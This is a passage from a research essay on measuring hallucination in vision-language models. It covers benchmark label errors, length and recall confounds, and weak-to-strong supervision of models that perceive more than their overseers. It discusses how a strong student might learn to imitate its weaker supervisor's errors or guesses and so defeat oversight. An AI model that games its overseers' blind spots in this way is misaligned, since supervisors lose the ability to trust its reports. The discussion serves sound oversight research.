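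A newer model can look worse than an older one because it mentions more objects. In Liang and colleagues' tests on AMBER, untrained InternVL3-8B hallucinated in 62.4% of its descriptions and LLaVA-1.5-7B in 35.6%. But InternVL3 mentioned 71.2% of the annotated objects, compared with 51.8% for LLaVA, and a slightly smaller share of its mentions were false (7.5% against 7.7%). If errors are independent, these figures correspond to about 12 object mentions per description for InternVL3 and five or six for LLaVA. On Object HalBench, InternVL3 hallucinated about half as often as LLaVA.

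*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) measured how much of the improvement in hallucination scores from preference training comes from shorter captions. It made untrained models more likely to end their captions early and compared them with trained models at the same recall. For three trained models, stopping early reproduced most of the improvement in CHAIR$_i$. Some improvement remained at equal recall, so shorter captions don't explain all of it. Among the trained models whose recall had dropped sharply, extending the captions added few new kinds of object, so longer captions alone can't restore their recall.

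Other methods of reducing hallucination have the same problem. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) reports that its method shortened captions from 61.1 words to 29.6 on average and lowered recall from 0.78 to 0.70. When both models were limited to 64 tokens, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object still fell from 28.0% to 21.5%. But the modified model's captions were still shorter, so this only partly controls for length. *Less is More* (2024) found that truncating captions or penalizing length reduced hallucination but also lowered recall. Its own training method lowered recall by about two points, which the paper defends as an acceptable loss in exchange for fewer guesses.

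That position is reasonable for some uses. A blind person crossing a road may prefer a short, reliable description, while someone searching a photo archive may want a complete one. But in either case, the lower score isn't evidence that the model sees better.

### What the main tests count

| Test | What it counts | Size | What or who scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | Absent objects in captions, from 80 types | Usually 500 images | A program, using MSCOCO labels |
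| Object HalBench | Absent objects in detailed descriptions | 300 responses | A program, using MSCOCO labels and captions |
| AMBER, descriptions | Absent objects and coverage, from a fixed vocabulary | 1,004 images | A program, using its own annotations |
| AMBER, questions | Correct yes-or-no answers | 14,216 questions | A program |
| POPE | Correct yes-or-no answers about objects | Three sets of 3,000 questions on the same 500 images | A program, using MSCOCO labels |
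| MMHal-Bench | Any hallucination, plus informativeness | 96 questions | A text-only GPT model |
| MHumanEval | Any hallucination | 146 answers | People |
| RefoMB | Wins against GPT-4V's answers | 99 development and 261 test questions | GPT-4, using a long description |

CHAIR, Object HalBench and POPE all draw on MSCOCO, as do some of the prompts that Yu and colleagues used for training. CHAIR only checks for objects of 80 types, so it doesn't penalize a caption that invents a lighthouse or gets a car's color wrong. AMBER has its own images, but *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) describes how it too ignores nouns outside its vocabulary. AMBER also measures how often a description mentions absent objects that the scene makes plausible, which helps detect guesses from context.

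A more basic problem with POPE is that many of its answers are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people recheck all 500 images. Of the questions labeled "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those labeled "no". One supposed motorcycle was actually a scooter. Overall, about 5.5% of the answers were wrong, which is larger than the accuracy gains of many methods. For example, five rounds of CSR raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE accuracy by only 1.3 points.

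The errors also favor models that often say "yes". InternVL2.5-26B, which answered "yes" 54% of the time, ranked first of 17 models by average F1 on the original labels but tenth on the corrected ones. The 78-billion-parameter version rose from twelfth to second. POPE may mark a student that has learned to be more careful wrong for saying there is no motorcycle, so it can also understate real improvement.

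Correcting the labels doesn't make the test much harder. Many models get over 90% of both kinds of question right, and Augustin and colleagues consider POPE saturated because so many of the remaining false positives are label errors. They offer DASH-B as a supplement, with harder pictures that don't contain the object in question.

*Measuring the Measurers* (2024) checked several of these tests by repeating them and by giving models equivalent versions. Scores on POPE and on AMBER's questions changed between versions because some models tend to agree with a question and others tend to disagree. The caption tests weren't very consistent between versions either. Tests graded by a language model gave slightly different results even when repeated unchanged.

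MMHal-Bench results depend heavily on the text-only grader, because any score below 3 counts as a hallucination (*ReWEIGH the Evidence*, 2026). When Yu and colleagues had people check 100 MMHal-Bench comparisons between models, the checkers agreed with 85. They agreed with 96 on RefoMB, where the grader's description of each image averages 706 words.

Different papers also use different graders. Xiong and colleagues had to switch to another version of GPT-4 when OpenAI withdrew the original, and *ReWEIGH the Evidence* uses GPT-4.1 mini. Published hallucination rates for the same untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B range from 52.7% to 63.5%. Comparing a trained model from one paper with an untrained model from another could therefore create or hide a ten-point effect.

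### How small a difference can they detect?

Yu and colleagues' student beat its labeler on MMHal-Bench by only two questions out of 96, with hallucination rates of 32.3% and 34.4%. The standard error of the student's rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.323 \times 0.677}{96}} \approx 0.048$$

or nearly 5 percentage points, so a difference of two points tells us almost nothing. The table applies the same calculation to other tests. It treats the two models' results as independent. Because both models answer the same questions, the true errors are probably somewhat smaller.

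| Test | Improvement from training (points) | Standard error | Student's lead over its labeler (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses | 44.0 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| MHumanEval | 22.6 | 5.7 | 8.9 | 5.8 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | 31.2 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| MMStar | 2.1 | 1.7 | −16.2 | 1.8 |

The improvements on the three hallucination tests are 4 to 13 times their standard errors, so chance can't explain them. This is strong evidence that feedback reduced the student's hallucination. The evidence that the student overtook its labeler is weak, because chance could easily explain its leads.

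Results on RefoMB suggest the same thing. Training raised the student's overall win rate by 6.3 points on the 99 development questions but only 2.7 on the 261 test questions, a gain small enough to be due to chance. The gain in trustworthiness shrank less, from 10.3 points on the development questions to 7.6 on the test questions.

### Answering "no" more often

Yu and colleagues' student model improved in both accuracy and F1 on AMBER's yes-or-no questions. This seems like good evidence of better perception, because such answers leave no room for brevity or style, but a model can also improve its scores by changing how readily it says "no".

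Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, explain that AMBER's F1 measures performance on questions whose correct answer is "no". If accuracy $A$ and F1 score $F$ cover the same set of answers, we can work out the share of all questions that a model correctly answers with "no":

$$t = \frac{F(1 - A)}{2(1 - F)}$$

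The share it correctly answers with "yes" is then $A - t$. For the two students in the RLAIF-V experiments, this gives:

| Student | Correct "no" answers | Correct "yes" answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 46% | 27% | 73.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, after feedback from LLaVA-NeXT | 63% | 14% | 76.8% |
| OmniLMM, before | 58% | 29% | 86.5% |
| OmniLMM, after self-feedback | 60% | 28% | 88.0% |

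LLaVA's correct "yes" answers fell by half. Its accuracy still rose because about two-thirds of AMBER's questions have the answer "no". On a test with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, the same changes would have lowered its accuracy from about 76% to 68%. So LLaVA seems mostly to have become more reluctant to say that something is there. OmniLMM shows no such shift, and its smaller gain is more likely to be a real improvement in telling true statements from false ones.

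These shares are estimates from published averages, and confirming them would require the models' individual answers. But Zhang, Mao and colleagues describe the same kind of change in some of their own models, which answered "yes" less often and so missed more things that were present.

### What happens to general ability?

Yu and colleagues concluded from the student's small gain on MMStar that their method didn't harm general ability. Other researchers' measurements are less favorable. Xiong and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

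| Training | MMHal-Bench, out of 6 | MME perception | MME cognition | MM-Vet | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.94 | 1510.7 | 348.2 | 31.1 | 33.3 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.04 | 1362.7 | 302.9 | 26.7 | 35.4 |
| CSR | 1.96 | 1524.2 | 367.9 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Feedback from LLaVA-Critic | 2.07 | 1500.4 | 350.7 | 32.2 | 34.2 |

RLAIF-V reduced hallucination far more than the other methods, but it lowered the MME perception score by 10% and the MM-Vet score by 4.4 points. The MMStar score rose in the same comparison, so the decline wasn't general. Neither the MMStar nor the MM-Vet result is conclusive on its own, because the MMStar gain is only slightly larger than its standard error and MM-Vet has only 218 questions.

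Another team found almost the same fall in MME perception, which makes the result more convincing. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with ordinary DPO on RLAIF-V data. MME perception fell from 1496.7 to 1356.7, while the score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, rose from 60.6 to 66.4. MME cognition hardly changed. With their own method, which also trains on edited images and questions, perception fell by 7% instead of 9%.

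MME consists of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to half of them is "yes", so a student that had started to answer "no" too often would lose points. That would explain how the same training could raise scores on AMBER and lower them on MME. The student may also have moved away from the short answers that MME requires, as Qwen-VL-Chat did when it was trained to prefer GPT-4V's answers. In either case, the lower score would not mean that the student perceives less, although a user who asks whether there is a car in the picture still gets more wrong answers.

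### Reasons to think the gains are real

The best evidence comes from human judges, who found hallucinations in about a third fewer answers on MHumanEval after training, both for LLaVA-1.5-7B and for OmniLMM. These reductions are three to four times their standard errors. People can spot errors of any kind, including ones outside the 80 object types. This evaluation also didn't use a GPT grader, so the reductions can't come from a student learning to suit one.

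Hallucination also fell on several automatic tests, but these results are not fully independent, because all of MHumanEval's questions come from MMHal-Bench and Object HalBench. Saying less would also improve a model's scores on all three.

Liang and colleagues addressed that objection more directly by comparing descriptions that named the same real objects. Students trained on feature-based labels hallucinated about half as often as those trained on a judge's labels, in both the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5. Brevity can't explain this difference, though the comparison doesn't include the untrained models.

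In the on-policy results, LLaVA-1.5-13B's hallucination rate on AMBER fell by about a third with feature-based labels, while its coverage rose slightly. Coverage may have held up partly because answers from the same student are similar in length. Within a typical on-policy pair for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the lengths differed by 14%, compared with 52% when the answers came from a pool of 12 models.

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* also found an improvement at equal recall. Together, these results show that feedback can make descriptions more accurate without making them less complete. That is valuable, but the student may only have stopped guessing, not learned to see better.

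### Do the gains carry over to newer models?

Most of the evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that hallucinates a lot and so has plenty of room to improve. Results for newer models are mixed.

In Liang and colleagues' experiments, training on VLFeedback's answers and GPT-4V's ratings of them helped LLaVA-1.5-7B but not InternVL3-8B. InternVL3's hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 27.0% to 30.3%, which could be chance, and its rate on AMBER hardly changed. An obvious explanation is that the answers came from older models, so even the preferred ones may have been worse than what InternVL3 would write.

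That can't be the only reason, because a judge's labels also did little for InternVL3 when it learned from its own answers. Feature-based labels helped with both sets of answers, lowering the hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 21.0% even with the older models' answers. So InternVL3 could still improve, but it needed better labels than LLaVA did.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 5,700 pairs from the RLHF-V dataset, in which people had corrected the answers of other models. Ordinary DPO gave these results:

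| Measure | Before | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination | 43.2% | 30.6% |
| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | 44.4% | 22.6% |
| AMBER, mentions of plausible but absent objects | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucinated answers | 49% | 52% |
| MMHal-Bench, score out of 6 | 2.62 | 2.53 |

The model's descriptions improved a great deal but its answers to specific questions didn't, as one would expect if it had mainly learned to describe less. Confirming that explanation would require coverage figures. Zhang, Mao and colleagues' own method, which puts more weight on words that the model seems to be guessing, improved both the descriptions and the answers, and lowered the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench to 41%.

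They also report that DPO lowered the model's accuracy on AMBER's questions from 90.0% to 86.2% while raising F1 from 86.0 to 88.9. These figures can't all be right if they cover the same questions. By the formula above, the accuracy and F1 from before DPO imply that at most 41% of the questions have the answer "no", while those from after DPO imply at least 55%. The untrained model's accuracy and F1 may have been swapped, in which case DPO barely changed its accuracy.

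Preference training doesn't always reduce hallucination. Neuhaus and Hein tested two InternVL2.5 models before and after MPO, a form of preference training aimed mainly at reasoning. On the corrected POPE labels, the 26-billion-parameter model wrongly reported an object 215 times on average before MPO and 319 times after, and its F1 fell from 91.3 to 88.2. The 8-billion-parameter model also got slightly worse.

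Some of the apparent benefit of feedback in newer models may also come simply from further training on their own captions. In the experiment by Li, Fan and colleagues with Qwen3-VL-2B, random labels did almost as well as verified ones on one of the two CHAIR measures.

### What a convincing evaluation would report

Researchers should report coverage and average answer length alongside every hallucination rate. It would be even better to compare models at equal recall, with the untrained model stopped early as a baseline. For yes-or-no questions, researchers should report accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", which would reveal a shift toward answering "no".

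The tests also need to be larger. If two models hallucinate in about a third of their answers, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between them requires about 1,400 questions, nearly 15 times as many as MMHal-Bench has. Fewer would be enough if the analysis compared the models question by question, so papers should report how often each model was right where the other was wrong. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much of a difference comes from the seed rather than the method.

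A grading model should come from a different family than the labeler, and the same version of it should grade every model in the comparison. People should also grade a few hundred answers without knowing which model wrote them, marking important omissions as well as false statements.

To support the claim that a student sees better, an evaluation would have to show that it now correctly reports details it used to miss. Before training, researchers could set aside questions about small or easily confused details that the student gets wrong, half with the correct answer "yes" and half with "no". They should also retest an untrained copy on these questions, because a model that sometimes guesses will get some of them right the second time.

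## What do these results imply for supervising models that see more than we do?

In almost every experiment so far, a person could have checked an answer by looking carefully at the image, but for some images and questions nobody can. A model has superhuman perception of a property if it can reliably identify that property from an image when trained people can't do so from the same image. The term applies to one task at a time, and it already fits a few medical tasks.

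### Where models already see more

Ophthalmologists can't tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) cites a neural network that can, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97. This means that, given one man's eye and one woman's, the network ranks them correctly 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

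In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that networks can also predict a patient's self-reported race from X-rays (AUC 0.91 to 0.99) and mammograms (AUC 0.81). Radiologists generally consider this impossible. The team looked for the cue the networks used and didn't find it. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. One ninth of a chest X-ray usually worked almost as well as the whole image, and the networks still succeeded after a filter had removed all recognizable anatomy.

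Newer cases have more medical value. Mayo Clinic reported in 2026 that its REDMOD system found signs of pancreatic cancer in CT scans that doctors had originally read as normal, up to three years before diagnosis. It caught 73% of these cancers, compared with 39% for radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm beats radiologists at spotting early pancreatic cancer*. For scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, the figures were 68% and 23%. Detection rates alone can mislead because a system can catch more cancers by flagging more scans. But PANDA, which reads CT scans taken without contrast dye, beat the average radiologist both at catching cancers and at avoiding false alarms, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* (2026).

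The labels for sex and race came from patients' records, and those for early cancer from later diagnoses, rather than from people looking at the image. These systems show that images contain information people miss, but they don't show that feedback from a weaker visual judge could help a model extract it.

They are also specialists, whereas general multimodal models have mostly lagged behind people on everyday pictures. For example, the leading models that Khan and colleagues tested as judges missed many errors that people could see. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

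### Grounds for hope

Confirming a detail is often easier than finding it. A person may overlook a small bird in a photograph of a forest but recognize it after reading a model's description of where it is. A labeler can therefore check claims that it would never have produced itself. If the student's features already contain the bird, the feedback only has to train the student to report it, not to detect it.

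Burns and colleagues tested the second part of this argument on images. Their weak supervisor, a 2012 image classifier called AlexNet, labeled 40,000 photographs. The students were DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. Burns and colleagues left these models unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on their features.

| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student with AlexNet's labels | Student with true labels | Performance gap recovered |
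|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students outperformed their supervisor. The stronger one scored higher but left more of its ability unused, and this shortfall could be worse when the gap between student and supervisor is much larger.

Another result from Burns and colleagues, on language tasks, suggests a use for weak labels even when the student copies some of their errors. A simple classifier trained on correct labels to read the answer from a model's internal vectors was right 72% of the time. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. So the weak labels had made the correct answers easier to extract. If this carries over to images, a developer could train on many weak labels first and then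 get more from a smaller number of reliable ones.

These results may not carry over to models that see more than we do, because they all concern things people can see. AlexNet's categories are animals and household objects, and the hallucinations that feedback has reduced are mostly of things like benches and motorcycles. The labelers in these experiments made mistakes, but they could usually see what a claim was about, unlike a supervisor who still sees nothing after the model has pointed to the spot.

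One study shows how much pointing can reveal. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) trained a network to recognize sex from retinal photographs and studied visualizations of what it responded to. These suggested 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Nine held up in 100 new images, and five of those also held up in another 400. For example, male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and a darker area around the optic disc.

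The researchers then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people without medical expertise. Both groups scored about 50% before the lesson and about 66% after it, according to the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*. People can see some of what the network uses once they know where to look, but much of it apparently remains invisible to them. The researchers could tell the five real differences from the nine false leads only because they knew each patient's sex.

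### Which claims can a weaker supervisor check?

| How the supervisor can check the claim | Example | What feedback can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Look where the student points | There is a bird on the left branch | To mention the bird only when it is there |
| Enlarge or measure | The distant sign says "Barber" | To read the sign correctly, if the labeler gets an enlarged crop |
| Consult a record or wait for an outcome | This patient has early pancreatic cancer | To make better predictions, but not to give the right reasons |
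| No known way | The shape of the ribs shows the patient's race | Style and caution, but not accuracy |

A claim can move up this table as tools improve. For example, the total length of the blood vessels in a retina is hard to judge by eye, but software can measure it.

Outcomes are the most promising source of labels for superhuman perception. They don't always require a long wait, because hospitals have old scans of patients whose later diagnoses they know. Sometimes a doctor can also produce the outcome on demand. In *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a tumor would light up under a contrast agent, with a balanced accuracy of 83%. A doctor can check such a prediction by giving the patient the agent and scanning again.

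An outcome usually shows only whether the overall prediction was right, though. If a model writes that the tissue near the bile duct looks abnormal and the patient develops cancer, the sentence about the tissue may still be wrong. Experts who checked solutions for Multimodal RewardBench similarly found many with the right answer but flawed reasoning. Negative outcomes are also ambiguous at first, because a flagged patient without a diagnosis may be healthy or may have cancer that hasn't been diagnosed yet.

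When there is no outcome to check, a developer can at least test whether a model's results are consistent. The ASCO Post's *AI model enables earlier detection of pancreatic cancer on routine CT scans* reports that REDMOD's results agreed 90% to 92% of the time on repeat scans. Its findings are therefore unlikely to be random noise, but a model that consistently made the same mistake would also pass this test.

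### A labeler with a blurred picture

A labeler that has to answer yes or no will give a verdict even on details it can't see. Suppose a student receives a street photograph 4,000 pixels wide, and its labeler receives a copy 500 pixels wide. The letters on a shop sign are 24 pixels high in the original and 3 pixels high in the copy, which is too small to read.

The student writes a short description with six claims about large objects, and a detailed one that adds four claims about small things such as the name of the shop. Its claims are true 95% of the time for large objects and 90% of the time for small ones. The labeler rejects 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones about large objects, but 40% of all claims about small ones, whether true or false. The last two columns show the expected number of rejections, first with the blurred copy and then if the labeler can also look at full-resolution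 crops and judge small objects as accurately as large ones.

| Description | True claims | False claims | Rejections, blurred copy | Rejections, with crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Detailed | 9.3 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

If both descriptions make the same six claims about large objects, and the labeler judges those claims the same way each time, the short description wins 87% of the time with the blurred copy and ties otherwise. DPO then treats 3.6 true details as hallucinations. A length filter like the one in RLAIF-V would discard some of these pairs, but among descriptions of equal length, those that mention only large objects would still tend to win.

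The labeler also gives the student no signal about getting small details right. In the formula for expected rejections, $em + (d - e)f$, the rates $d$ and $e$ are both 0.4 for small objects, so the term that depends on false claims is zero. If two descriptions differ only in the name on the sign, the correct name and the wrong one each win 24% of the time, and the rest are ties.

A real labeler would probably do worse, because it would judge claims by how plausible they seem. If the shop is a bank with bread in the window for a charity sale, the labeler might reject the true claim that the sign says "Bank" 60% of the time and the false claim that it says "Bakery" only 20% of the time. The false claim would then win in 48% of pairs and the true one in 8%. A student that can read the sign would learn from these labels to guess instead.

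With the crops, a correct reading of an ordinary sign beats a wrong one 76% of the time and loses 1%. The short description still wins 41% of its comparisons with the detailed one and never loses, because the score gives no credit for true details. The developer would have to reward true details separately. Cropping helps only because the labeler's only handicap is resolution. Enlarging a CT scan is unlikely to help a radiologist if the tissue looks normal at any size.

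The developer could instead let the labeler answer "can't tell" and ignore those claims. This removes the penalty for true details the labeler can't confirm, but it also removes the penalty for invented ones. If the developer also rewarded the number of claims, the student would earn more by inventing details. The developer would then rely on the student to apply what it learned from large objects to small ones.

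Burns and colleagues got mixed results when they tested whether models that learn from easy problems can solve harder ones. Models fine-tuned on the solutions to easy chess puzzles did well on the average puzzle, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as they had without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On language tasks, large models that learned only from easy examples often performed well.

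### Where the comparison with today's models breaks down

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about supervising superhuman models. The first, which they call imitation saliency, is that a future model trained on human data will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may learn to give its supervisor's answer instead of the true one. In their experiments, the largest students copied their supervisors' errors less than smaller students did, but those students had never learned to imitate small language models.

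This problem may already exist for images. Multimodal models learn largely from captions, which record what someone noticed and thought worth mentioning. If feedback favors descriptions that match what a person would notice at a glance, the student has already had plenty of training in writing them.

The blurred labeler is especially easy to imitate because a student that sees the full image can work out what a smaller copy would show. A rule such as "the labeler rejects anything small" is very easy to learn. Burns and colleagues did something similar with text, giving the student all of the supervisor's features plus some more. The student could predict the supervisor's mistakes and ended up hardly better than the supervisor. When they used equally accurate labels with random errors, the student did much better than its labels. EleutherAI's *Weak to strong* points out that a student can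 reduce its training loss by modeling its supervisor's inaccuracies.

The second problem is pretraining leakage. The models in the language experiments had probably read human discussions of similar tasks, so weak labels may have drawn out answers they had already learned. Multimodal models also learn much of what they know about street scenes from people. But people couldn't have written captions explaining how male and female retinas differ, because nobody knew. If a model has learned such a difference, that knowledge may be much harder to draw out.

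The AlexNet experiment partly avoids this problem because the DINO models never saw a label or a caption, but the categories were still ones that people can recognize. A useful first step would be to check whether a general multimodal model encodes something people can't see. Researchers could train a small classifier to predict patients' sex from the model's internal vectors for retinal photographs. If the classifier fails, weak feedback probably has little to draw out.

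Yao and colleagues' proof that a student can surpass its supervisor makes a related assumption, that the supervisor's own solution points at least partly toward the truth. Before their lesson, the ophthalmologists' guesses about sex had no detectable connection with the truth, so the proof gives no reason to expect that a student trained on those guesses would do better.

### The experiment that would bear on the question

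*Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (Li, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing study with a vision-language model. It compares training CLIP on labels from a weaker vision model with training it on true labels. The pictures cover 345 everyday categories in six styles, including sketches and infographics. Two standard ways of adapting CLIP overfitted to the weak labels, leaving it about as accurate as the weak model.

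The study's own method did better by 3.67%. It leaves CLIP's encoder unchanged and learns one vector for each category, starting from CLIP's vector for a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". This presumably keeps the student close to what it had already learned. But the student only had to choose a category, and people can recognize all the categories, so the study doesn't test what happens to details that a labeler can't see.

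A more direct test would use pictures whose contents are fully known, such as computer-generated street scenes or scanned documents. The student would see each picture at full resolution and write several descriptions. A judge model would check the claims in them against a lower-resolution copy, without access to the correct answers. Researchers would then train copies of the student on the same pairs of descriptions with four sets of labels: the judge's labels from the reduced copy, its labels from the full picture, labels based on the known contents, and random labels. The difference in results between the first two sets would show the effect of weaker perception alone. Results with the true labels would provide the ceiling for calculating the performance gap recovered.

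The important results concern details that disappear in the reduced copy. Researchers should count how many such details each student reports correctly and how many it invents. If the invented details become rarer and the correct ones don't, feedback on what the labeler can see has made the student more truthful about what it can't. If both become rarer at the same rate, the student has only learned to avoid small details. Researchers should also repeat the test with other handicaps, such as removing color or hiding part of the picture, because a student might imitate one kind of weak labeler more easily than another.

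Burns and colleagues suggest also testing their approach with human supervisors, for example by having third graders supervise the strongest models. Retinal photographs would allow a similar test with adults. Ophthalmologists who have learned the five features could label thousands of images by sex, with about 66% accuracy, and a student model could train on those labels. The patients' recorded sex would stay hidden until the final evaluation. Because the ophthalmologists would all rely on the same few features, they would tend to misjudge the same eyes. A second student model should therefore train on equally accurate labels with random errors, to show how much of any shortfall in the first comes from the ophthalmologists' shared errors.
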